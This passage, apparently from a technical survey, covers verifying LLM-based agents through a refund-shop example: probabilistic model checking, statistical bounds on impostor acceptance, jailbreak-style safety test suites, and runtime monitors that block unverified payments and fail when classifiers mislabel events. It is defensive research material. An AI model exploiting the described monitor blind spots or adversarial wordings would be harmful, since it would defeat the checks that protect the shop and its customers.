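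A shop that runs its own language model can make its replies exactly repeatable. Willison (2025) describes code from the company Thinking Machines that made Qwen3-8B deterministic by making the arithmetic independent of how the server batches requests. Alternatively, the shop could check the 72 replies, store them in a table, and have the controller look up the answer instead of calling the language model. Gross's networks are also repeatable, since their weights don't change once the language model has written them. Neither solution works for free-text answers from a hosted language model in design B, so the formal model should give each branch a probability there rather than assume a single fixed reply.

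### Following the tokens

In principle, a developer can calculate the probability of a whole reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but there are too many possible replies to do this for all of them. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that follows only the likely ones. From a given starting text, it takes the most probable next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a maximum k. It repeats this after each of those tokens, up to a chosen length. The model checker Storm then checks the resulting tree as a Markov chain. The method depends on a few tokens holding most of the probability. For Google's Gemma, the top three held more than 90% on average.

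LLMChecker assigns the probability of all omitted tokens to end states, where the text stops. In one test, Mistral 7B continued the phrase "The player won because" for five tokens, with α at 0.8 and k at 15. The tool calculated a 3.65% probability that the text would lean towards male terms. Each step may omit up to 20% of the probability, or more if the 15-token limit applies. Even at 20% per step, the tree would cover only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the probability after five steps, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3.65% to about 71%.

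Leaving out less likely tokens changed the result in a smaller test on Gemma 2B. The reported probability was 0.004 with at most nine tokens considered at each step and 0.005 with effectively no maximum, while the tree grew from 499 states to 9,637. Because of this omission, a reported probability of zero means only that none of the likely continuations broke the rule.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by including the unexplored probability in the result. The tool also builds a tree of tokens, and it always extends the most probable unfinished text next. At any moment, the total probability is divided among finished replies that satisfy the rule, finished replies that break it, and unfinished text. The probability of satisfying the rule is at least the first share, and at most the first and third shares combined. Suppose BEAVER examined design B's reply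 to one impostor and found 90% of the probability on "no", 0.8% on "yes" and 9.2% unresolved. The language model would then accept this impostor with probability between 0.8% and 10%. The developer can stop the search at any time and still have correct bounds.

The evaluation of BEAVER used five language models with downloadable weights and 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The toxicity task was to find prompts that draw a toxic reply from a model more than 10% of the time. BEAVER found 7.6 times as many of these prompts as random sampling did, and it ran the models less than a quarter as often. Random sampling often repeats a likely reply, which adds no information.

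The bounds can still be wide. For the toxicity prompts, which the researchers had chosen as difficult, the average probability that Qwen3-4B would give a non-toxic reply was between 68% and 91%. BEAVER also needs the token probabilities, so a shop can't use it on a hosted language model whose provider doesn't reveal them. The guarantee holds only for sampling at temperature 1.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities vary between runs on the same input, mostly when they are between 0.2 and 0.8 and very little when they are near 0 or 1. A 1% chance of accepting an impostor would therefore be fairly stable, but a chance near 50% might not be.

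### Why whole conversations are out of reach

Neither tool comes close to checking a full conversation. LLMChecker's tree for Mistral 7B had about 255,000 states after five tokens, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. BEAVER takes only about two minutes per prompt, but its replies had at most 32 tokens. If a language model has just three plausible tokens at each step, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible 50-token replies. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search grows explosively as replies get longer.

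A conversation also includes the customer's messages, which have no token probabilities. An exact result for one transcript does not apply to the next customer, who phrases the answers differently.

Design B outputs only a yes or a no, so if the language model had to answer with a single token, the shop could read the probability directly. But many current language models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the answer depends on it, so the problem of length remains. Wadhwa and colleagues dealt with this by drawing 50 reasoning chains at random for each prompt and calculating bounds on the answer that follows each chain. The bounds for each chain are exact, but any conclusion about the prompt as a whole depends on the sample. Reading the reasoning is also not a reliable way to predict the answer. In a coding task, for 22% of one language model's chains that contained secure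 code, and 49% of another's, the probability of secure code in the final answer was below 90%.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) studies neural networks that carry a memory from one step to the next while interacting with an unpredictable environment. It proves that checking temporal-logic rules with no time limit is undecidable for such systems, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Checking rules that cover a fixed number of steps is decidable.

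Some unlimited rules can still be proved despite the theorem. Hosseini and colleagues proved in about ten seconds that one network, with two layers of 16 neurons, would keep a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to language models, because the systems it covers store exact real numbers. A language model on a real computer, with a maximum transcript length, has finitely many states, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle but far too large to carry out. The time needed to check bounded rules grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, even for networks with at most a few dozen neurons.

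The worst-case proofs about the refund flow avoid this limit because they don't analyse the language model.

### Counting transitions in recorded conversations

Most differences between replies don't affect the controller. Thousands of differently worded questions keep the conversation in Identify, so the formal model needs only the total probability of staying there. A developer can estimate this by counting how often past conversations did so.

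In *Do You Understand How I Feel?*, Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that conversations with a therapy chatbot meet given requirements. They used a collection of counselling and therapy conversations in which each utterance has labels for the phase of the session and the speaker's act, such as asking or informing. The probability of an act in a phase is its share of all the acts in that phase. The probability of moving to a particular next phase is that phase's share of the cases with the same current phase and act. The formal model also tracks time and the patient's mood, which changes continuously according to an equation. The researchers simulated the model many times in UPPAAL and counted how often each requirement held, a method called statistical model checking.

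They then compared the formal model's transition probabilities with conversations they had set aside. They describe the match as good but give no overall accuracy figure, so it is hard to judge how much a developer could rely on the results.

Dettori and colleagues also used the formal model to compare three ways for the therapist to choose the next act: at random, as often as in the data, or whichever act improves the patient's mood most. UPPAAL used simulations to estimate a range for each probability. For a sufficiently positive ending, the range was 20% to 29% when choosing for mood, 17% to 26% for random choice, and 10% to 19% for imitating the data. Dettori and colleagues conclude that choosing for mood was best on all three of their requirements. But the ranges overlap in five of the six comparisons with the other strategies, so the evidence for most of that conclusion is weak. The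 ranges account for error from the limited number of simulations, but not for error in the transition probabilities.

The refund shop could count transitions across all its customers from its logs. It could not get the probabilities of 0.01, 0.70 and 0.29 for impostors that way, because the logs don't show who was an impostor, and a successful impostor appears in them as "identity verified". The shop would have to hire people to impersonate customers, with those customers' permission, and count how often the language model accepted them.

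## How far can the estimated probabilities be trusted?

Suppose the shop's hired testers make 300 attempts to pass design B's identity check, and the language model rejects them all. The true probability of acceptance could still be 1%, because at that rate all 300 attempts would fail about 5% of the time.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. To show that the language model accepts fewer than one attempt in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts with no acceptances. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours. One acceptance raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the number of attempts needed to about 47,000.

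When some attempts succeed, the uncertainty in the estimated probability is usually given as a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. If the true probability were at the upper end of the interval, a count as low as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. If it were at the lower end, a count as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. Ten acceptances in 1,000 attempts give an interval of 0.48% to 1.83%. "95% confidence" means that the method produces an interval containing the true probability in at least 95% of such experiments.

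Hoeffding's bound gives the sample size in advance. After n tests, the chance that an estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²), so estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 tests. Because the bound holds for any true probability, it requires more tests than necessary for rare events. With 8 acceptances in only 800 attempts, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is already 0.43% to 1.96%. An error of one percentage point is also large when the probability is about 1%.

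These formulas assume independent attempts. If ten testers make 100 attempts each, a persuasive tester affects all 100 of their own results. With a correlation of only 0.05 between attempts by the same tester, the 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 168 independent ones. One remedy is to calculate the range by repeatedly drawing whole groups of related results at random. *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of medical safety in three-turn conversations, resamples scenarios 5,000 times, keeping each scenario's turns together.

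*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary sampling usually finds no cases of a very rare output, so the lower bound on its probability is zero. Importance sampling finds more cases in the same number of tests. Developers draw replies from an altered language model that produces the rare output more often, then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the alteration makes a reply 100 times as likely, that reply counts as one hundredth of a case. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the method to single replies. Extending it to conversations would require a description of how the user responds to each reply, which the shop doesn't have for impostors.

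### Carrying a range through the calculation

The earlier calculation used exact probabilities of 0.01 for acceptance and 0.70 for another question, which gave an impostor a 3.3% chance of reaching Verified with unlimited attempts. Suppose the tests support only ranges, 0.005 to 0.02 for acceptance and 0.65 to 0.75 for another question. The impostor's chance is the acceptance probability divided by one minus the probability of another question, so it could be anywhere from 1.4% (0.005/0.35) to 8% (0.02/0.25), an almost sixfold range.

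An interval Markov chain gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. If someone also chooses between actions, the model is an interval Markov decision process. For the bounds to be consistent, *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) requires the lower bounds for each state and action to add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. Otherwise no probabilities within the bounds could add up to 1.

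In the example, the probability of a handover to staff is the remainder, between 0.23 and 0.345. To find the worst case, a model checker can start with the lower bounds of 0.005 for acceptance, 0.65 for repetition and 0.23 for handover, which add up to 0.885. It then distributes the missing 0.115 among the transitions, starting with those that help the impostor most. Acceptance rises by 0.015 to its upper bound of 0.02, and repetition rises by the other 0.10. Handover stays at 0.23, and the result is again 8%. Storm, the probabilistic model checker from the previous section, supports interval models, as Volk and colleagues show in their tutorial.

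With a limit of three attempts, the estimated share of impostors the shop pays ranges from 1.0% to 4.6%. The shop required this share to be at most 3%, and the single estimate of 2.19% seemed to meet that requirement. Because the range extends above and below 3%, the interval model neither proves nor refutes that the requirement is met. Basing the estimates on about 4,500 attempts with the same proportions would bring the upper figure below 3%. Even then, if each of the two ranges has 95% confidence, the shop can be only 90% confident that both are right.

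A lower bound of zero causes a different problem: the transition might not exist. Suppose the testers never saw the language model hand over to staff, so the interval for that transition starts at zero. If the true probability is zero and Identify repeats with probability 1, the conversation can stay there forever. A developer therefore can't prove that conversations end with probability 1. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the standard way to combine a formal model with an automaton for the rule still works if no interval has a lower bound of zero. With such intervals, verification becomes like a game against an opponent who sets the probabilities, and it needs a special class of automata.

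Interval models can also be too cautious. If the language model judges first and second attempts in the same way, one unknown number determines both probabilities, but an interval model lets them vary separately. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) write transition probabilities as expressions in shared parameters and estimate each parameter from all the relevant data. Their ranges were substantially narrower than those from the usual interval methods. The shop would need a good reason to believe that the parameter is shared, since a wrong assumption would make the range too narrow.

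Precision also depends on how often tests reach a state. *ProbGuard* (2025), which learns a Markov chain from recordings of agents, defines the chain as accurate if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimates are within ε of the true values. Under Hoeffding's bound, estimating the probability of one transition to the required precision takes 18,445 visits to the state where it starts. If only one test conversation in 50 reaches that state, the shop needs about 922,000 conversations.

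### When the current state leaves out too much

More data can't correct a chain whose states omit something important. For example, two impostors may both be in Identify after one failed attempt, where one gave an entirely wrong delivery address and the other got only the house number wrong. The controller stores the same state for both, but the language model's output depends on the transcript, so it may be more likely to accept the second impostor.

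In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how behaviour persists within a conversation. They had three open-weight language models answer sequences of related questions and recorded whether each reply showed a given behaviour, such as refusing. On one set of unsafe requests, the probability of a refusal was 0.90 after a refusal and 0.33 after an answer. The two figures would be equal if the previous reply made no difference. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns.

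Some of this persistence may come from the questions. Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other, and a language model is likely to treat similar questions alike even in separate conversations. Shuffling the questions weakened the effect, which fits either explanation. The cause hardly matters for the shop, because an impostor's successive messages are also related.

To test the Markov assumption, a developer can group visits to a state by what happened before and compare what happens next. Suppose the language model accepts 10 of 1,000 first attempts and 14 of the 700 second attempts that follow. The acceptance rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, but a standard test would not reject the Markov assumption, because a difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. With too little data, a test may miss a violation large enough to matter. As the earlier calculation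 showed, an acceptance rate that doubles with each attempt roughly doubles the total risk over three attempts.

Adding history to the states reduces the problem but leaves less data for each state. The shop might record whether the impostor has claimed an emergency, or has already given one correct answer. Five such yes-or-no features split Identify into up to 32 versions, and keeping 1,000 attempts in each of the 32 takes at least 32,000 attempts.

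*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model instead. The conversation moves between a small number of hidden states according to a Markov chain, and the probability of a correct answer depends on the current state and the type of task. A run of failures then suggests that the conversation has entered a state in which correct answers are less likely. The method chooses the number of states by how well the hidden Markov model predicts held-out results. Experiments with language models from Anthropic and OpenAI suggested that ignoring the dependence on hidden states can make reliability estimates overconfident. However, these states have no fixed meaning, so the shop could not easily turn one into a rule for its controller.

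### Fitting a chain to recordings of agents

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that fits a Markov chain to recordings of agents and tests whether the chain is a good fit. Its motivating example is a refund agent that completes 72% of benchmark tasks. The developers want to know how the agent would perform with a higher step limit or an extra search tool, which they can't work out from a single success rate.

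TraceToChain describes each recorded step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. A clustering algorithm groups similar steps, and each group becomes a state. The chain also has two final states, success and failure. The program then counts transitions. If the recordings contain cᵢ moves out of state i, of which cᵢⱼ went to state j, and there are m states that are not final, the estimated probability is:

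(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (cᵢ + m + 2)

The added 1 keeps the program from treating a move as impossible merely because it is missing from the recordings. For the refund assistant, the shop should apply this correction only to permitted transitions. Otherwise, with six non-final states and 1,000 visits to Identify, the formula gives a direct move from Identify to Pay a probability of about 0.1%, although the controller never makes that move.

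The chain gives the probability of success within d steps. Let Q be the matrix of probabilities of moving between non-final states, I the identity matrix and R the list of probabilities of moving from each of them directly to success. The answer is the initial state's entry in:

(I − Q^d)(I − Q)⁻¹R

For the impostor in Identify, "success" means being accepted, Q is 0.70 and R is 0.01. The probability of success within three attempts is (1 − 0.343)/0.30 × 0.01, or 2.19%, as before.

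Before using the chain, TraceToChain checks its fit in two ways. The first check compares it with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states. The second-order chain nearly always matches the recordings more closely because it has more adjustable probabilities, so the program compares the chains using the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes each additional probability. The criterion is 2k − 2ℓ, where k is the number of adjustable probabilities and ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the chain gives to the recordings. The second check is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success among successful runs. TraceToChain accepts the first-order chain only if it has the lower Akaike value and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds no significant difference.

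In trials on artificial data, these checks accepted all 30 data sets that came from a first-order chain and rejected all 15 that came from a second-order one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test alone would have accepted all 15 second-order sets, so a developer who checked only whether conversations had the predicted length would have missed the dependence on history.

The main experiment used 400 artificial recordings for each of seven types of agent. TraceToChain fitted a chain to half of each set, and the researchers compared its predictions with the other half. The largest error in the probability of success within a given number of steps was 5.3 percentage points, and the median of the largest errors for each type was 4.8 points. The fitted chains passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for all seven types.

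All these recordings came from Markov chains, with some noise added to the features. The experiment shows that the program can recover a chain where there is one, but not that agents built on language models behave like one. The researchers acknowledge this and leave real recordings from two well-known benchmarks to future work, because those need stable definitions of each step's features.

The estimates are also too imprecise for the refund shop, because an error of five percentage points is larger than the 2% or 3% that the shop wants to estimate. In chains built from published summaries of agent failures, the 95% ranges for transitions between non-final states had a median width of about 11 percentage points. For one state, the estimated probability of moving directly to success was 3.4%, with a range of 0.4% to 9.2%. TraceToChain is better suited to estimating how often an agent completes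 its work than how often it makes a rare mistake.

### Counting whole conversations

The shop can avoid the Markov assumption by treating each complete conversation as one test. The testers play impostors from greeting to end, and the shop counts how many receive a payment. The Clopper–Pearson range is then valid whatever happens inside the conversations, if they are independent. However, the shop can no longer calculate what would happen if one transition changed.

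Testing single turns and multiplying the results is a poor substitute for testing whole conversations. If the language model behaves safely with probability at least 0.99 on every turn, regardless of earlier turns, the product guarantees only an 82% chance of safe behavior throughout 20 turns and 61% throughout 50. If 0.99 is only an average over test transcripts, the product isn't a valid bound. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to tighten such products by grouping similar turns into modes and bounding safety separately within and between modes. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe through a series of turns that are each acceptable.

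*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies whole-conversation testing to dangerous requests. Its method, C3LLM, builds a graph of 100 questions for each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, and links questions with similar meanings. A Markov process then draws random sequences of questions from the graph. The language model under test sees the full conversation, and the method assumes nothing about the model's memory because only the choice of questions is Markov. GPT-4o judges whether any reply reveals the harmful information, and each Clopper–Pearson confidence interval is calculated from 50 conversations.

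A range from 50 conversations is wide. Even if none of them contains a harmful reply, the range is 0 to 7.1%. The upper end is slightly more than 3/50 because a two-sided range divides the 5% chance of error between its ends. Amazon's Nova Premier had this median range on cybercrime under two of the four ways of drawing conversations. At the other extreme, the median range for DeepSeek-R1 was 72% to 94% under one of the four.

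How conversations are sampled could affect the estimated probabilities as much as the choice of language model. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the median range was 3% to 21% when the questions were random, some with an added prompt meant to defeat the safety training. It was 20% to 47% when each question was related to the previous one and the final question was close to the harmful goal. Both ranges are valid because they describe different populations of conversations. The language models tested are now old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current risks.

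*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for stating exactly which population a test covers. A Lumos program specifies the confidence level, the number of samples and the statistical method. It then draws a random situation, turns it into a prompt and records whether the reply was acceptable. The researchers rewrote C3LLM's conversation tests in Lumos.

Lumos guarantees independent samples only if the outside tools it uses keep no memory between runs and don't change. A shop could easily break the first condition by keeping a record of failed identity checks in its test accounts. The tenth impostor would then face a different assistant than the first impostor did.

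The method was tested on driving scenes with two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, using 200 samples for each range. When asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, Qwen2-VL answered correctly with probability 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. It was more accurate in rain when asked whether to brake. A single certificate for mixed weather would hide both differences. For example, if 10% of the scenes had heavy rain, the observed rates for right turns would average about 75%, which is below the range for clear weather and far above the range for heavy rain.

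The result also depends on how the software chooses tokens. Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether Qwen3 4B would reveal a private email address when given prompts designed to extract it. When they generated one reply per prompt with the usual settings, the estimated probability of no leak was 94% to 99%. BEAVER, the token-tree tool described earlier, accounts for every possible reply, and its bounds on the same probability averaged 52% and 76%. *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that tests examining only the most likely reply can miss the risk from other replies. If each sampled reply is harmful with probability q, then k samples contain at least one harmful reply with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

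The program or person that judges the replies adds its own errors. If a judge wrongly reports a failure in one harmless conversation in 1,000, the shop can't show a failure rate below one in 10,000 without checking the reports by hand. The impostor test largely avoids this problem because the testers know they are impostors and the controller records every payment.

### Customers who differ from the testers

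Simulated customers make large samples affordable. To create one, developers give a second language model a goal and a personality and let it talk to the assistant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The simulators were more uniform and cooperative than people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. They also often rated the assistant higher than people did.

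The estimated probability also depends on the choice of simulator. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The agent succeeded less often with simulated customers than with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on hard tasks, and more often on moderately difficult ones. Simulated customers were the poorest substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

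A shop could run 18,445 simulated conversations and get an estimate with a range of plus or minus one percentage point, even though a different simulator would have moved the estimate by nine points. The narrow range would be correct only for the simulated customers, so it would be misleading if applied to real ones. The estimated probability that an impostor succeeds is probably too low, because a cooperative simulator may give up where a fraudster would persist.

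Even if real users differ from the test population, the true failure probability is at most w times the tested one, provided that no kind of conversation is more than w times as common in real use as in the tests. With w = 2, a tested rate of 3.3% means a true rate of at most 6.7%. A shop could justify such a value of w for ordinary customers, whose habits change slowly, but an attacker can use a single wording in every conversation, however rare it was in the tests.

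### An impostor who looks for weaknesses

With a 3.3% chance of success per conversation, an impostor who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or about 97%. A total limit of three tries per account doesn't prevent this if the impostor is willing to target any account. With a 2.19% chance of success per account, an impostor who makes three tries on each of 100 accounts succeeds at least once with probability 89%.

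Errors that occur together change these figures. Suppose one account in ten has an order history that is easy to guess. The language model accepts an impostor with probability one third in conversations about those accounts and never about the others, so the average is still 3.3%. An impostor who makes a hundred attempts on one randomly chosen account then has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because nine accounts in ten are safe. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves more generally that if attempts share a hidden condition, the chance of at least one success is no higher than the formula for independent attempts gives, and the chance that all succeed is no lower. But an impostor who makes one attempt on each of 100 accounts still has a 97% chance of at least one success.

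The shared weakness may be in the language model itself. If some wording always works against it, an impostor who knows that wording will succeed in every conversation. Testing may not reveal the weakness. If testers would happen on the wording once in a million attempts, 30,000 attempts have a 3% chance of including it. Once one person finds it, others can copy it, so the shop's losses would come all at once rather than at the average rate.

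Against such an attacker, the probability that matters is the maximum over everything the impostor might type. Testers can show that this maximum is high by finding one message that works, but they cannot show that it is low, however many attempts fail. A probability that rests on the language model's judgement may therefore give the shop no useful bound on fraud.

The worst-case guarantee for coded guards is unaffected, because no wording can make the wrong digits equal the passcode in design A. In design B, code can still limit the damage. If the controller allows at most 40 refunds a day on the language model's judgement, each of at most €50, the shop can lose at most €2,000 a day to impostors the model accepts, even if it accepts every impostor.

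Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the situations they cover. Empirical guarantees cover the inputs tested, distributional ones cover a stated population of inputs, and universal ones cover every value the language model can return. The ranking is right for a fixed property, but fewer properties can be proved universally. For honest customers, such as owners whom design B wrongly rejects, a distributional estimate is still the best figure the shop can get.

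### After a new prompt or language model

A shop that finds a weakness will usually change the prompt, which makes the old estimates obsolete. It may also try several prompts and keep the best. Suppose it tests 20 prompts with 300 attempts each, and the true rate at which each prompt accepts impostors is 1%. There is a 63% chance that at least one prompt will accept none in testing. If the shop picked that prompt and applied the 3/n rule, it would wrongly conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%.

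*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) corrects for this choice. It calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of attacks that each prompt misses, and divides the permitted chance of error by the number of prompts. With 20 prompts, a 5% chance becomes 0.25% for each, and the bound after n clean tests rises from 3/n to 6/n. The shop would then need about 60,000 clean attempts instead of 30,000 to show a rate below one in 10,000. It could also choose a prompt using one set of tests and then test it on a fresh set, where the 3/n rule applies again.

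Detecting a change between versions also takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the acceptance rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, the shop needs about 2,300 attempts on each version. It can't save effort by replaying old conversations in full, because the recorded impostor was answering the old language model's questions. A replay is valid only up to the first point where the new model's reply differs from the old one's.

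If an outside company hosts the language model, it may update the model without notice, so the shop needs regular tests even when it has changed nothing itself. Suppose scripted impostors make 100 independent attempts a day and the shop raises an alarm if five or more are accepted that day. While the true acceptance rate stays at 1%, a false alarm occurs about once a year. If an update raises the rate to 10%, the alarm has a 98% chance of going off on the first day. If the rate rises only to 2%, the alarm takes about 20 days on average to go off.

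## What can a monitor guarantee during a conversation?

A monitor checks a conversation as it happens. It doesn't need an estimate of how often the language model makes mistakes, and it keeps working when a hosting company changes the model without notice. But its verdict covers only the events it has received so far, and it can be wrong if those events are wrong.

### From a rule to a verdict

The three-state automaton that tracked verification during the search of the flow can also monitor a live conversation. The model checker ran it along every path of the formal model, while a monitor runs it only along the path the conversation takes, reading one event per step.

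*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitor with two functions. The function δ gives the next state from the current state and the event, and λ gives the verdict for that new state. For the refund rule, λ returns "undecided" in N (not verified), "kept" in V (verified) and "broken" in X (violated). Once the monitor reaches V or X, no later event can change the verdict.

Here are the verdicts for two conversations. In one, the customer with the broken blender enters the correct passcode on the second attempt. In the other, a customer returns to an open claim in the faulty flow with the state "Resume case".

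| Step | Blender customer | Verdict | Returning customer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greet | undecided | Greet | undecided |
| 2 | Identify | undecided | Resume case | undecided |
| 3 | Identify | undecided | Decide | undecided |
| 4 | Verified | kept | Pay | broken |
| 5 | Decide | kept | End | broken |
| 6 | Pay | kept | | |
| 7 | End | kept | | |

A customer who fails the check and goes to a member of staff never leaves N, so the verdict is still "undecided" when the conversation ends. The developer can fix this by adding a transition that returns "kept" when the conversation enters End from N, since no payment can follow.

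### Rules that need a deadline

The rule "the customer eventually gets an answer", or ◇*answer*, is a liveness property, so the monitor can return "kept" as soon as an answer arrives but can never return "broken".

A shop would probably want the stronger rule that every question eventually gets an answer, □(*question* → ◇*answer*). Even an answer doesn't settle this rule, because the customer may ask another question. At every point in the conversation, some continuations satisfy the rule and others violate it, so the monitor would always return "undecided". The usual term for such a rule is "non-monitorable".

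As before, a deadline solves the problem. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) uses a rule language in which every time interval has an upper limit. Each formula therefore has a finite horizon, a point by which the monitor has enough of the conversation to determine whether the formula holds.

*ProbGuard* gives an automaton for rules of the form "whenever *a* happens, *b* follows within K steps". The automaton is idle until *a* occurs, then counts down. If *b* arrives in time, it returns to idle, and if the countdown runs out, it enters a permanent violation state. In the published definition, the countdown starts at K and the violation comes only if *b* is still missing at step K + 1, so *b* can arrive one step late. Enforcing a limit of three turns therefore requires starting the countdown at two.

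A monitor that only counts turns can't detect a missed deadline if the assistant crashes, because no more events arrive and the countdown stops. The monitor in *Timed Runtime Monitoring for Multiparty Conversations* (2014) has its own clock and raises a timeout when a deadline passes without the required action.

The shop must also decide what counts as an answer. If any reply counts, "I'll look into that" satisfies the rule, but checking whether a reply addresses the question requires interpreting the text.

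### Before the action or after it

Ferrando distinguishes observation events from decision events. An observation event, such as an entry in the payment log, reports something without delaying it. A decision event comes before an operation, and the software holds the operation until the monitor responds. Only a decision event gives the shop a chance to stop an unverified refund.

Ferrando proves that the completed actions never break a safety rule if four conditions hold:

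- Every action with an outside effect passes through a point where the software can hold it.
- Checks and actions happen one at a time, so the monitor's history is up to date.
- The monitor rejects every action that would break the rule.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, blocks the action.

The proof is by induction. The rule holds before the first action, a blocked action changes nothing, and the software releases an action only if the rule will still hold afterwards. The €5 credit that the assistant pays directly from Identify violates the first condition, and a controller that goes ahead with a payment when the monitor times out violates the last condition.

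The monitor also has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. Suppose the language model requests a payment too early and the controller blocks it. If the three-state automaton treats the request as a payment, it moves to X and stays there. The controller would then refuse the refund even after the customer had entered the right passcode. Resetting the monitor after each rejection could erase a real verification. In Ferrando's solution, the monitor checks whether the current request is allowed given what has actually happened, and a separate log records the rejected attempt.

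A monitor cannot enforce a rule that depends on information missing from the events it receives. For example, it cannot enforce the earlier rule that each account needs its own verification unless the events include the account number.

Gatti and colleagues designed RV4Chatbot as a general framework for monitoring conversations between people and chatbots, and knew of no earlier work on this apart from their own. RV4Chatbot checks each turn twice. After the classifier has recognised the user's intent, the chatbot sends the intent and its details to the monitor. Unless the verdict is "false", the chatbot then chooses an action and sends that to the monitor before carrying it out. If either verdict is "false", the chatbot explains the problem to the user and waits for another message.

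The Rasa version doesn't fully achieve this. It adds the monitor as a "policy", a component that Rasa consults when choosing the next action. Rasa gives its policies only the actions it has already executed, so the monitor can stop the chatbot just after a wrong action but not before it. Gatti and colleagues accepted this limitation because a developer needs only one 150-line file and three lines of configuration to add the monitor. For Dialogflow, they wrote a script that generates a new program to control the conversation, which sends each message and action to the monitor first so that the monitor can prevent a wrong action.

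Gatti and colleagues tested both versions with a chatbot that adds and removes objects on a simulated factory floor. The monitor checked three rules: the user must not put an object in an occupied position, must not refer to an object that isn't there, and must send messages that the classifier recognises with more than 60% confidence. The monitor added no noticeable delay in a 12-message conversation. The researchers say that it worked as expected but give no detection rates.

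The published rule about occupied positions also ignores removals. Once the user has placed an object somewhere, the rule forbids placing another there for the rest of the conversation, even if the user has removed the first one. A monitor that applied this rule perfectly would reject a reasonable request to reuse an empty position.

### When the monitor has to interpret text

The controller can report exactly when it enters the Pay state. A monitor checking the earlier rule "never promise a refund before paying it" also needs an interpretation of each reply to determine whether it promises a refund.

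TemporalGuard, which Cohen and colleagues presented in 2026, converts messages into true-or-false statements, such as "this reply promises a refund". According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it then applies rules in past-time temporal logic, which refer only to the conversation up to the moment of the check. For example, a rule could be "if this reply promises a refund, the controller has already paid one".

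*SpecGuard* (2026) uses separate propositions for the user's current message, the current reply and the history of the conversation. A proposition about the history might state that a goal from an earlier turn is still active. *SpecGuard* compiles each rule once into a finite-state monitor, and an alarm lists the turns and propositions that caused it. Propositions about the history make the monitor simpler, but they require more interpretation of the text, since deciding whether an old goal is still active may require reading the whole conversation.

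*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) checks agents against European data-protection law. It uses existing tools for the temporal rules and adds a new interpretation step that turns an agent's conversation into typed events.

An automaton that correctly processes the propositions it receives can still give the wrong verdict on the conversation if those propositions are false, and a single error can make the verdict permanently wrong. Suppose a text classifier decides when a customer has proved their identity, and it wrongly reports "verified" for one message in 200. If the errors are independent, there is about a 5% chance of at least one such error in ten messages. After that error, the monitor returns "kept" for the rest of the conversation, whatever payments the assistant makes. Classifier errors can also cause false alarms. Under the same independence assumption, a classifier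 that wrongly detects a promise in 1% of replies would cause a false alarm in about 18% of conversations with twenty replies.

Errors may not be independent. Suppose private data can leave the shop only if two filters both miss it, and they miss it 2% and 3% of the time. Both miss it 0.06% of the time if they fail independently, but this could rise to 2% if they tend to fail on the same messages. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on the probability of a violation that holds for any correlation between such errors, though the shop still has to estimate each filter's error rate.

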